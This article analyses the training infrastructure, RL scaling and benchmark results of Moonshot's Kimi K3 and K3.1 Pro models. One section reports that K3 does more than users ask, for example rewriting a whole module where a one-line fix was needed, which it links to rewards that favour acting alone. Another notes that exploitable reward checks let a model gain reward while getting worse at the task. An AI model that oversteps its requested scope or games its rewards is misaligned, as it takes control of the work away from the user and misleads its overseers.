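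Activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a token, use an eight-bit format called MXFP8. Training can fit weights to a coarse set of values, but not activations, because they change with every input. Moonshot says it chose the weight and activation formats to suit a wide range of hardware. It applied the rounding throughout post-training, so K3 was trained with much the same rounding errors that occur in use.

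K3.1 Pro's download page is tagged "compressed-tensors" and "8-bit precision". These tags are consistent with a compressed model but don't show which format it uses, because software often packs two four-bit weights into each eight-bit byte.

Moonshot also trained a small draft model to make K3 faster. The draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and K3 checks them all at once, which takes less time than writing them one by one. Moonshot trained the draft model directly to increase the share of guesses that K3 accepts. If K3 gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model gives them 0.5 each, the acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller probability for each token, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this rate, which is 0.22 here and falls to zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

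### The side effects Moonshot admits

Moonshot's launch post for K3 acknowledges that the model works badly when a harness leaves out its earlier reasoning. In an example from the model card, a user asks for three random numbers, and K3 lists five in its reasoning but gives only the first three. The user then asks for the other two. Those numbers exist only in the reasoning, so a harness that returns just the visible answer has lost them. Moonshot always kept the reasoning in place during training, so a history without it is also unfamiliar input for K3. Training with a variety of harnesses does not help with this if they all pass the reasoning back.

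K3 tends to do more than the user asked. Moonshot attributes this to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks, and the underlying cause is probably the rewards. In the billing example, a rollout that rewrites the whole module and passes every test earns the same reward as one that corrects a single line. Stopping to ask a question earns nothing in a sandbox with no user to reply. RL would then favour a model that makes its own decisions, and distillation would pass that tendency on to the student.

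Moonshot advises developers who want a more restrained agent to state its limits in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. For the billing program, such an instruction might forbid changes outside the date calculation. The developer therefore has to foresee what the model might do.

The company also admits "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't say what the gap is. Automatic checks may be a cause, since they measure whether the invoices have the right dates, not whether the explanation was clear or the model was pleasant to work with.

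Moonshot AI claims "consistent gains in every domain" for K3.1 Pro, but its account of the training mentions no remedy for any of these problems. Some outside evidence comes from Agent Arena, a ranking based on what users do and say during real sessions with agents. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro's score for praise against complaints was 7.7% above the average model's, compared with 1.3% for K3. This suggests the gap in user experience has narrowed. K3.1 Pro also led the open models in steerability, at 6.5% above average. Steerability measures how well a model changes course after a user corrects it, so K3.1 Pro could score well and still start by rewriting the whole billing module.

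### Whether K3.1 Pro kept the nine teachers

No available account says that Moonshot used nine teachers again for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot describes "joint RL" across hundreds of domains, and 问舟 also describes large-scale joint RL with K3 as the base. "Joint" most naturally means that one model was trained on all the domains together, which would remove the need for separate general, agentic and coding teachers. But K3.1 Pro still has three effort settings, which its training must have taught somehow, and Moonshot could have trained several teachers jointly, one for each effort level, and merged them afterwards.

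Moonshot AI probably repeated more than the RL stage to build K3.1 Pro. It says it removed cybersecurity material from both the RL environments and the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. If K3.1 Pro went through new mid-training, it most likely needed new fine-tuning before RL, which would have let Moonshot change every step of the K3 recipe.

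## The larger reinforcement-learning run behind Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI explains how it improved K3.1 Pro in one short paragraph of the launch post. It reports that it spent much more compute on post-training, ran joint RL across "hundreds of downstream domains", and found that each increment of RL compute now "delivers stable, predictable returns". It credits this to work on six parts of its training system: the RL framework, long-context inference, training efficiency, sandboxes, rollout scheduling, and a shared platform for checking the quality of environments. It doesn't describe the changes, but it has documented solutions to most of the same problems for K3, and K3.1 Pro's system presumably grew out of those.

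The added RL continues a plan from K3's technical report. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot distinguishes between using more compute to pre-train larger models on more data and using it for RL, longer reasoning and long agent tasks. The K3 report argues that open-weight developers had moved fast on the second approach but hardly at all on the first, and that most of their models remained at around a trillion parameters. With K3, Moonshot tried to catch up in size. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 but uses more compute for RL.

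### Training on hundreds of domains together

In joint RL, each update uses rollouts from many kinds of task. One batch might include the billing bug, a search for a tax rule, a 3D scene and a question about a lease. The tasks share the same parameters, so an update that improves the model in one domain also changes it in the others.

A two-parameter model can show how this helps or hurts. Suppose coding rewards rise fastest when the parameters move in the direction (3, 1), web research rewards in the direction (1, 2), and rewards for quick questions in the direction (−1, 2). For a small step, the change in a domain's reward is proportional to the dot product of the step and that domain's direction.

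| Update | Coding | Web research | Quick questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only, (3, 1) | +10 | +5 | −1 |
| Average of all three, (1, 1.67) | +4.7 | +4.3 | +2.3 |

Training on coding alone also helps web research, perhaps because both reward checking a result before relying on it, but it makes the model worse at quick questions. The joint update improves all three, though coding improves more slowly. A real model has far more parameters, so it has more room to improve in several domains at once, but some updates that help one domain may still hurt another.

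*Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) calls such conflicts the "seesaw effect" and says they are common when one model trains on several domains and token budgets. It presents K3's separate teachers as a solution adapted from DeepSeek V4, which had more than ten teachers. Joint RL instead has to manage the conflicts during training.

Moonshot had used joint training before. *Kimi K2* describes a joint RL stage with real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint RL on text and images, as part of a design meant to make each improve the other. K3.1 Pro therefore extends an older approach to more domains. The increase is hard to measure because Moonshot uses "domain" for categories of different breadth. K3's three domains were broad, and "coding" alone could contain dozens of the hundreds that Moonshot counts for K3.1 Pro.

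With so many domains, it is difficult to choose the mix in each batch. A coding rollout of a million tokens is as long as 500 answers of 2,000 tokens each, so it has as much influence as all of them combined if training gives every token equal weight. If training gives every rollout equal weight instead, each decision in the long rollout has very little influence. Moonshot has not explained how it balances the domains in K3.1 Pro.

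The launch post's claim of "consistent gains in every domain" is also hard to take literally. Suppose the model truly improves by three percentage points in each of 300 domains, and each measured improvement has a standard error of two points. Each domain then has about a 93% chance of showing a gain, but the chance that all 300 do is about one in a billion. Moonshot would need very large tests or much larger gains to show a gain in every domain, so the claim more likely refers to broader groups of tasks.

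### Rollouts that pause and resume

Rollouts on long tasks vary greatly in length, which wastes chip time. Suppose eight rollouts start together and finish after 10, 12, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 600 minutes. If training waits for all of them, the longest rollout delays the next update by more than nine hours, and the eight server slots are in use only 15% of the time.

Abandoning the slow rollout would be the simplest remedy, but it would waste the computation already done and bias the training, because the abandoned rollouts are mostly attempts at the longest tasks. The model would then get little training on the long tasks K3.1 Pro is meant to do.

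K3's training used partial rollouts instead. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the procedure:

1. The system generates rollouts until a set fraction of them, λ, has finished.
2. It pauses the others and keeps their text and sandboxes.
3. It updates the model.
4. The paused rollouts continue in the next round, with the updated model.

With λ at three quarters, the system in the example would stop after 25 minutes, when six of the eight rollouts had finished. The places would have been in use 76% of the time. The remaining idle time comes from rollouts that finish early. *APRIL* (2025), a paper on the same problem, reduces it by starting more rollouts than the update needs. If an update needs eight, the system might start twelve, stop when any eight have finished, and save the other four for the next round.

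*Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* traces the method to SEED RL, a 2020 system for other kinds of RL, and notes that Moonshot used it to train its earlier model Kimi k1.5. The k1.5 system was synchronous, meaning it stopped generating once it had enough rollouts for an update. Asynchronous systems such as AReaL keep generating on some chips while others train the model, and switch to the new weights when they are ready.

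In both versions, several successive models generate parts of the same rollout. If each round lasts 25 minutes, the 600-minute rollout spans 24 rounds and contains text from 24 models. Later updates may have changed the behavior that produced the early parts. A standard correction weights each piece of text by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. But these ratios multiply over a long text. If the current model gives each token a probability just 1% higher, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. This may be why K3's training limits the drift between models token by token instead of over the whole rollout.

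Partial rollouts are documented only for K3. Moonshot says it improved rollout scheduling for K3.1 Pro. The improvement might be a better choice of λ, better estimates of which tasks will run long, or a change to asynchronous training.

### Million-token training on limited hardware

An RL system alternates between generating rollouts, which takes a lot of memory for each rollout's history, and training, which takes memory for gradients and every layer's intermediate results. K3's system was co-located, meaning that the same chips did both jobs in turn. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that this kept one RL experiment with a million-token context within "a few hundred GPUs". The full training of K3's nine teachers may have used many more chips.

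The KDA layers limit a paused rollout with a full window to about 27 GiB of attention records, but 200 such rollouts still take up more than five terabytes. K3's system moves records it doesn't currently need from the chips to the host computers' ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper.

An agent also reads a lot during a rollout, since every file and test result goes into the context. Moonshot AI reports that FlashKDA processes input text 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as an earlier open-source implementation on NVIDIA's H20 chip. In K3.1 Pro, the sparse attention layers probably contribute to the improvement in long-context inference that the launch post mentions. They would make long rollouts cheaper during training as well as for customers. The link to training is an inference, because Moonshot's short description of the RL run does not mention the attention layers.

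Training on a finished rollout has its own memory problem, because the software needs intermediate results from every layer to calculate the adjustments. Storing just one vector of 7,168 numbers per token per layer, at two bytes per number, takes 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens. Wallstreetcn's article on K3's pre-training describes a program called the Unified Activation Manager, which can keep each result on the chip, move it to the host's memory, compress it to eight bits per number, or delete it and recalculate it when needed. Deleting results saves the most memory but adds computation. Moonshot could use the same program in RL, where long rollouts increase the memory needed.

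After each update, the system must send the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would take almost two minutes to send over a single connection of 50 gigabytes per second. The compressed version is 1.56 terabytes and would take about half a minute. Real systems use many connections at once, but the smaller transfer is still another benefit of training K3 with rounded weights from the start. Because of that training, the compressed model can generate rollouts without behaving very differently from the version being trained.

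Outside developers have run into the same difficulties. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the company Applied Compute rebuilt parts of its training system to adjust all of K3's parameters. It describes "an extraordinary amount of stress" on training, communication and storage. The company's changes included generating rollouts at low precision and reducing memory use, and it tested the system by training a coding agent.

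### Virtual machines that stop while the model thinks

Every agentic rollout needs a sandbox, and each sandbox is idle most of the time. Suppose the model reasons for 49 seconds about the billing bug and then runs a test that takes one second. The sandbox is idle for 98% of that time, the highest share Moonshot gives for K3. If thousands of sandboxes stay active while they wait, they take up processors and memory that others could use.

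Moonshot first tried containers, which separate programs from one another but have all the programs on a machine share the operating system's core, or kernel. *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* notes that agents in these containers caused kernel panics, which crash the operating system, and deadlocks, in which programs block one another indefinitely. Because the kernel is shared, one agent's mistake can end many unrelated rollouts.

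AgentENV, the replacement, gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent can mount disks, start containers or run another virtual machine inside its own. Moonshot developed AgentENV with the open-source group kvcache-ai, and the two released it on 27 July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The release contains the sandbox system but not the RL software that controls it.

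Pausing a sandbox has to preserve both its files and its running programs. Suppose the agent starts the billing program, edits the date file and then goes back to an earlier state. If only the files go back, the running program may still have the newer code in memory, which would make the next test result misleading. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on saving sandboxes, notes that some well-known agent programs have this weakness because they use the version-control program Git to restore only the code files.

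AgentENV saves the whole machine, in three main steps:

1. It pauses the virtual machine and records the state of its processor and devices.
2. It finds the parts of memory that have changed since the last save and copies only those.
3. It closes the disk layer that holds recent changes and puts an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer, so the older data needs no copying.

AgentENV can save a sandbox in as little as 133 milliseconds and resume one in as little as 49. *DeltaBox* reports that Firecracker, the virtual-machine software AgentENV is based on, usually takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds to save and 120 to 700 milliseconds to restore. AgentENV's best times are below both ranges, but the two sources measured different sandboxes, and a sandbox with many changes takes longer to save.

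At these speeds, pausing a sandbox makes sense even for short waits, because a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Pausing and resuming once takes 0.18 seconds, or 0.4% of a 50-second step. At the slow end of the ordinary range, it would take 2.7 seconds, or more than 5%.

The same mechanism lets AgentENV fork a sandbox, or start one or more new sandboxes from its exact state. K3's reward checks run in forked sandboxes. Sandboxes that start from the same saved state also share one copy of its memory, and the system copies a part only when a sandbox changes it. Together with methods for reclaiming unused memory, this allows the sandboxes on a machine to be allocated up to 6.5 times as much memory in total as the machine physically has.

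Xu (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, gives the exact totals from K3's technical report. Training and evaluation created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, or about 34 per image. Images are templates with an operating system and software already installed. The sandbox total differs from the number of rollouts because it includes tests and probably many forks, and because some rollouts need no sandbox. No comparable count is available for K3.1 Pro. The larger RL run probably needed more sandboxes, unless Moonshot used most of the extra compute for longer rollouts.

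### Checking the environments

More RL compute is useful only if the environments reward the right behaviour. A faulty environment's tests may reject correct solutions, accept wrong ones, or give different results for the same solution. Its starting files may also contain the answer. In the billing example, a test that depends on today's date could pass in January and fail in March.

Random errors weaken the reward. Suppose a check rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A correct solution earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model still learns in the right direction but more slowly. Errors the model can exploit are more harmful, because added compute can then raise the training reward while the model gets worse at the actual task.

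There are too many environments to inspect by hand. Spending five minutes on each of K3's 1.5 million images would take about 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years for one person working full time. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* describes creating tasks automatically by combining pieces of knowledge from a graph of related topics. This makes tasks easier to produce, but it also raises the risk of repeating one error in thousands of them.

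Moonshot has explained the rewards for some of K3's tasks, but the only thing it says about K3.1 Pro's platform is that it is shared. It doesn't describe how the platform checks tasks, though some basic checks could be automated. The platform could submit a known correct solution, which should pass, and an unchanged copy of the starting files, which should fail. Repeating both would expose unreliable tests. It could also flag tasks that every rollout passes or every rollout fails, since these teach the model nothing. A shared platform would at least let a team working on finance tasks use the same checks as a team working on code.

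### The computation in one rollout

At two operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token. Training on that token takes about three times as many, 6.3 × 10¹¹. The software first runs the token through the network again. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how to change each weight and how each layer's input affected the result. Each calculation takes about as many operations as running the token through the network.

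For a rollout of a million tokens, generation and training together take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, not counting the comparisons with earlier tokens in the 24 Gated MLA layers, which add a great deal at that length. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, a comparison takes about 512 operations. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons in each of the 96 heads in each of the 24 layers, or 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations for one forward run. Generation takes that many operations, and training takes about three times as many.

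| Tokens in the rollout | Generating | Training | Comparisons with earlier tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The comparisons are a small part of the total at 10,000 tokens but about three quarters of it at a million. These figures are for K3's full attention, and the sparse layers in K3.1 Pro should reduce the comparisons. For example, if each new token were compared with only 2,048 earlier ones, a million-token rollout would need about 250 times fewer comparisons, not counting the work of selecting those tokens. The real selection size may be different.

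300 NVIDIA H100 chips working at 30% of their top speed would take roughly 36 seconds to do the arithmetic for a single million-token rollout with full attention, so they could handle about 2,400 rollouts a day. Each rollout would take far longer than 36 seconds to finish, because the model generates its tokens in sequence and has to wait for its tools.

The calculation leaves out other computation. Each task usually needs a group of rollouts, and a group of eight multiplies the total by eight. Teacher models have to process the student's output during distillation, and other models may grade answers that no automatic test can score. When a paused rollout resumes with new weights, the server may have to reprocess its whole history. Some rollouts fail because of sandbox faults and contribute nothing to training. The calculation also excludes the CPUs that run the sandboxes.

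Chip time also isn't proportional to the number of operations. Generating text is usually slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves, because the chips spend much of their time reading weights and attention records from memory. Generation can therefore take most of the time in an RL run even though training does most of the arithmetic, so Moonshot's work on scheduling and inference could let it do more RL on the same chips.

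### No published total

Neither Moonshot nor outside estimators such as Epoch AI appear to have published a figure for the compute used in K3.1 Pro's post-training. The Chinese coverage repeats Moonshot's description. Huxiu reports a large increase, particularly for joint RL, but gives no number of operations, chips or chip hours. Moonshot has not published the total for K3's post-training either, so knowing that the amount had doubled or tripled would not be enough to calculate the size of the new run.

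An estimate based on K3's sandbox count has a very wide range. If each of the 51.2 million sandboxes accompanied one rollout of 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 4 × 10²³ operations, around a seventh of the estimate for Kimi K2's pre-training. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, it would be about 5 × 10²⁴, nearly twice the K2 estimate. The real average rollout length could lie outside this range, and the number of sandboxes is a poor substitute for the number of rollouts.

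It therefore remains unknown whether K3.1 Pro's RL was small compared with K3's pre-training or came close to it. "Substantially larger" fits both.

### Whether more RL gives predictable returns

Public research supports the idea that RL can scale predictably, under certain conditions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of running RL. They described the relation between compute and performance with an S-shaped curve:

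R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is its starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" found that some choices in the training recipe change the model's performance ceiling, while others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. With a stable recipe, a curve fitted to the early part of a run could predict the rest, which the paper confirmed in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

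Two invented recipes show why this is useful. Both start at 40% and have B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point at one unit of compute, while Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% but reaches its halfway point at a quarter of a unit.

| Units of compute | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 58.8% |
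| 8 | 66.7% | 59.4% |

A developer who compared the recipes using one unit of compute or less would choose Y, even though X does better in a larger run. Fitting the curves early could prevent this mistake. The table also shows that returns diminish even when they are predictable. Recipe X gains 5 points when compute rises from one unit to two, but only 2.7 when it rises from four to eight, which adds four times as much compute.

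Moonshot's claim is therefore plausible, but K3.1 Pro was trained under harder conditions than those in the study. Khatri and colleagues worked mainly with maths problems, whose answers are easy to check, and measured progress on held-out problems of the same kind. K3.1 Pro's training covered hundreds of domains, including long agent tasks in which the tools, sandbox and reward can go wrong. Each domain may improve at a different speed and level off at a different point. Average performance can follow a smooth curve while some domains stop improving or get worse.

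To support the claim, Moonshot would have to publish scores from several points in the run, the compute used up to each point, and preferably a forecast made before the run ended. The public has only the finished K3 and K3.1 Pro. Two points cannot determine a curve with four unknowns, even if the compute for each were known. The models also differ in their attention layers and probably in their mid-training, so not all of the difference between them comes from RL.

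Experiments by outsiders confirm that K3 can learn from further RL, at least on a small scale. LMSYS reports a run in which K3's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model that solves 94% of the problems in MathVision. The run may have limited the length of K3's answers, in which case part of the gain would come from learning to work within that limit. The run shows that the training software works on a model of this size, but it is much weaker evidence of how much K3 would gain from a run as large as Moonshot's.

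### Chips and outside training data

The hardware used for K3.1 Pro is as uncertain as the amount of compute. Moonshot AI described its computing power as not ample when it announced K3's weights and technical report. Wallstreetcn estimates that the company has several thousand chips equivalent to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, but probably no large installation of the newer GB200 NVL72 systems. This is an outsider's guess about K3's pre-training, and Moonshot may have had access to other chips by October.

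In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and of training their own models on those answers. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. The accusation predates K3 by five months, so it is not direct evidence about K3 or K3.1 Pro.

If Moonshot did use another company's answers to train these models, the most natural place for them would be the fine-tuning examples, which a model learns to imitate. They would be harder to use in the distillation that produced K3, because companies selling access to closed models generally don't provide token probabilities for text written by another model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* also describes all nine of K3's teachers as built in-house. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts,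 but one that has first learned from better examples will succeed more often, which gives it more to learn from.

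## Gains in multi-step coding and debugging

On the coding tests with results for both models, K3.1 Pro scores between 2 and 54 percentage points higher than K3. The largest gains are on jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. On Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, the gain is only about 5 points.

### What the coding tests measure

In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent does realistic jobs on a computer with limited resources, and Moonshot AI describes the scoring as "strict task-specific tests". If the billing bug were one of the jobs, the tests would check the dates on the invoices, and an agent that explained the bug clearly but didn't fix it would get no credit.

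Terminal-Bench 3.0 is much harder than version 2.1. In July, K3 scored 88.3% on version 2.1, half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. On version 3.0, which has 74 tasks in seven domains, the highest score the Terminal-Bench team measured was GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.4%.

Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon is Moonshot's private test, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. It covers several fields of engineering and measures whether an agent can carry a job through many steps, use its tools and solve the whole problem. SWE-Marathon, an outside benchmark, also consists of long coding jobs.

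Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 tests agents on research tasks in a terminal. Its 70 tasks come from scientists' own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, and the score is the share of tasks an agent resolves. The published scores are all consistent with three attempts per task, or 210 in total. K3.1 Pro's 38.1% would then mean 80 successful attempts, and the 7.1% that the Terminal-Bench team measured for K3 would mean 15.

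The independent tester Artificial Analysis ran both Kimi models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, a test of scientific programming. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports those results. The other scores for K3.1 Pro and the closed models come from Moonshot's launch table, which 问舟 reproduces.

| Test (scores in percent) | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
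|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, run by Artificial Analysis | 13 | 67 | — | — |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, reported by Moonshot | — | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 7.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | 55.95 | 61.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 73.7 | 77.1 | — | — |
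| SciCode, run by Artificial Analysis | 59 | 61 | — | — |

Some of these pairs are only roughly comparable. K3's scores on SWE-Marathon and DeepSWE date from July, while K3.1 Pro's come from version 1.1 of both tests, which may differ from the versions used for K3. On SWE-Marathon, Claude Fable 5 scored 35.0% in July, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 45.6% on version 1.1. That rise is about as large as Kimi's, so part of both could come from changes to the test.

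The comparisons with closed models are even looser. Maier notes that Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in Claude Code, and took its competitors' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. Moonshot's table also labels the closed models "with fallback", which probably means a second model took over when the first declined a request.

The 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is too small to show which model is better on this test. On a test with 74 tasks, like version 3.0, it would be about half a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing set-up alone can change scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. K3.1 Pro's deficits of 25 and 30 points on Terminal-Bench-Science are too large to dismiss in this way.

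### Why one test shows 54 points and another 5

Moonshot and Artificial Analysis got nearly the same Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for K3.1 Pro, 65.7% and 67% respectively. K3 scored 13% on 4.0, which is surprising because it scored 88.3% on version 2.1 and did well on other coding tests.

All-or-nothing scoring partly explains the size of the gain, because it magnifies improvements on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p then solves a share p²⁰ of the tasks. A score of 13% corresponds to a p of 90.3%, and a score of 67% to a p of 98.0%. The error rate per step would therefore have fallen from 9.7% to 2.0%, about a fifth of its earlier level. That is a large improvement, but it sounds less dramatic than a fivefold rise in the score.

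However, this does not explain why the gains on the two tests differ so much. If Kimi Code Bench worked the same way and K3.1 Pro made a fifth as many mistakes there too, the score would have risen from 55.95% to about 89%, but Moonshot reports 61.2%. Either K3.1 Pro really improved more on the terminal tasks, or something specific to Terminal-Bench 4.0 lowered K3's score.

A comparison with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, suggests that something held K3 back on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3 scores 13% and GLM-5.3 scores 41.8%. The two models are within about a point of each other on Terminal-Bench-Science (7.1% for K3 and 8.1% for GLM-5.3), SWE-Marathon (42.0% and 42.5%) and DeepSWE (67.5% and 66.9%), and K3 is ten points ahead on Moonshot's long-horizon test. If K3 had matched GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gain to K3.1 Pro would have been about 25 points instead of 54. GLM-5.3's Terminal-Bench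 4.0 score comes from Moonshot's table and K3's from Artificial Analysis, so a difference in set-up could account for some of the gap.

K3 may have run out of time. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 56.4 minutes per task for K3 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, about two and a half times as long as for Claude Fable 5. K3 took 83 turns and wrote 120,000 tokens per task, or about 35 tokens a second if it spent the whole time writing. Artificial Analysis later measured 77 tokens a second for K3.1 Pro, which could write the same amount in 26 minutes. If a task had a 40-minute limit, this increase in speed would be enough to turn a failure into a pass, even if the work were identical.

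That calculation exaggerates the difference, because K3 spent some of the 56 minutes waiting for its tools. Confirming the explanation would require knowing how many K3 runs hit a limit on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the published scores don't show. If time did matter, K3.1 Pro probably gained from faster generation rather than brevity, since it wrote 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models.

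K3's faulty shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a terminal, are a better-documented weakness. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on users' sessions with agents, K3 was 4.5% below the average model in the reliability of these commands. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is 7.9% above average, the best result of any open-weight model. An agent on Terminal-Bench does nearly everything through shell commands, so this weakness would lower its score more there than on a test that also involves a lot of reading and code editing.

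The harness is a less likely cause, since K3's scores on Kimi Code Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE changed by less than a point when Moonshot switched harnesses. K3 is sensitive to harnesses that fail to return its earlier reasoning. This fault could have caused a very low score in Artificial Analysis's runs, but there is no sign that it occurred. In an assessment of K3 for software teams, Tabbit warned more generally that Moonshot's July table mixed several harnesses and that K3 had too few independently repeated results from a single harness.

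K3.1 Pro's training probably also resembled Terminal-Bench more closely than K3's did. Moonshot was still reporting scores on version 2.1 when it launched K3, so it probably did not prepare K3 for the tasks in version 4.0. K3.1 Pro's added reinforcement learning took place in environments with the same basic form as a terminal test. This practice would make the score misleading only if the environments copied the benchmark's tasks so closely that the skill did not carry over to other work, and no published account gives evidence of that.

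The scores on Terminal-Bench-Science make a narrow effect of this kind less likely. K3.1 Pro gained 31 points on its scientific research tasks, and other companies' models improved as quickly. Scores rose from 30.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 63.3% for Opus 5.5, and from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Several developers seem to have made fast progress on terminal work at the same time, whatever Moonshot did differently.

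K3 had a smaller gap to close on Kimi Code Bench. It scored 55.95%, within three points of Opus 5.5, which was released after K3, and the best score in Moonshot's table is GPT-6 Astra's 66.5%. Moonshot may also have used earlier versions of its own benchmark to guide K3's development, which would have left fewer easy improvements for K3.1 Pro. The 5-point gain may also be imprecise, since it amounts to about four tasks if the new benchmark has about 80, as version 2.0 does.

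The sources therefore suggest that K3 was unusually weak at terminal work for a model of its general ability, partly because of faulty commands, and that later training largely corrected this. Time limits may also have lowered K3's score. The 5-point gain is probably closer to the improvement on coding jobs that K3 already handled well.

### Results from users' sessions

Agent Arena measures models on jobs that people actually bring to them, so it is a useful check on the benchmarks. Its November ranking draws on more than 17,500 long sessions. 问舟 explains that the site looks for signals in each session rather than asking users to vote for the better of two answers. These signals include shell command errors and users confirming that a job is finished, praising, complaining or correcting the agent. The site then uses a randomised method to estimate how much better each model does than the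 average one. Randomisation matters because users who choose their own model might give the hardest jobs to the strongest one.

K3.1 Pro was 5.1% above average overall, compared with 0.9% for K3. It was first among open-weight models in each of the ranking's three categories (coding, work and chat) and 13th among all models, behind closed ones. Its being level with Opus 5.5 on one terminal test does not show that the two are level in general use.

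The rate at which users explicitly confirm that the model has completed the task hardly changed, from 3.8% above average for K3 to 3.9% above for K3.1 Pro. A model can issue fewer faulty commands without finishing more tasks if its predecessor already corrected most of its own mistakes. In the billing example, K3 might mistype the command that runs the tests, read the error message and try again. K3.1 Pro gets the command right the first time, which is faster and less irritating for the user but produces the same corrected invoice.

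Confirmed success rose by 0.1 points, though this measure misses the many satisfied users who close the window without confirming anything. If the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores applied to everyday work, K3.1 Pro would complete five times as many jobs as K3, and confirmed success would probably have risen much more. Most everyday jobs are presumably much easier than the benchmark's, and K3 could already do them.

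In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) asks why the model met "a mixed reaction with such incredible benchmarks". The reasons may include small changes on familiar jobs and the model's results on two harder kinds of coding work.

### Rebuilding programs and making engineering decisions

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to large ones like the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent has no internet access and may take up to a thousand steps and six hours.

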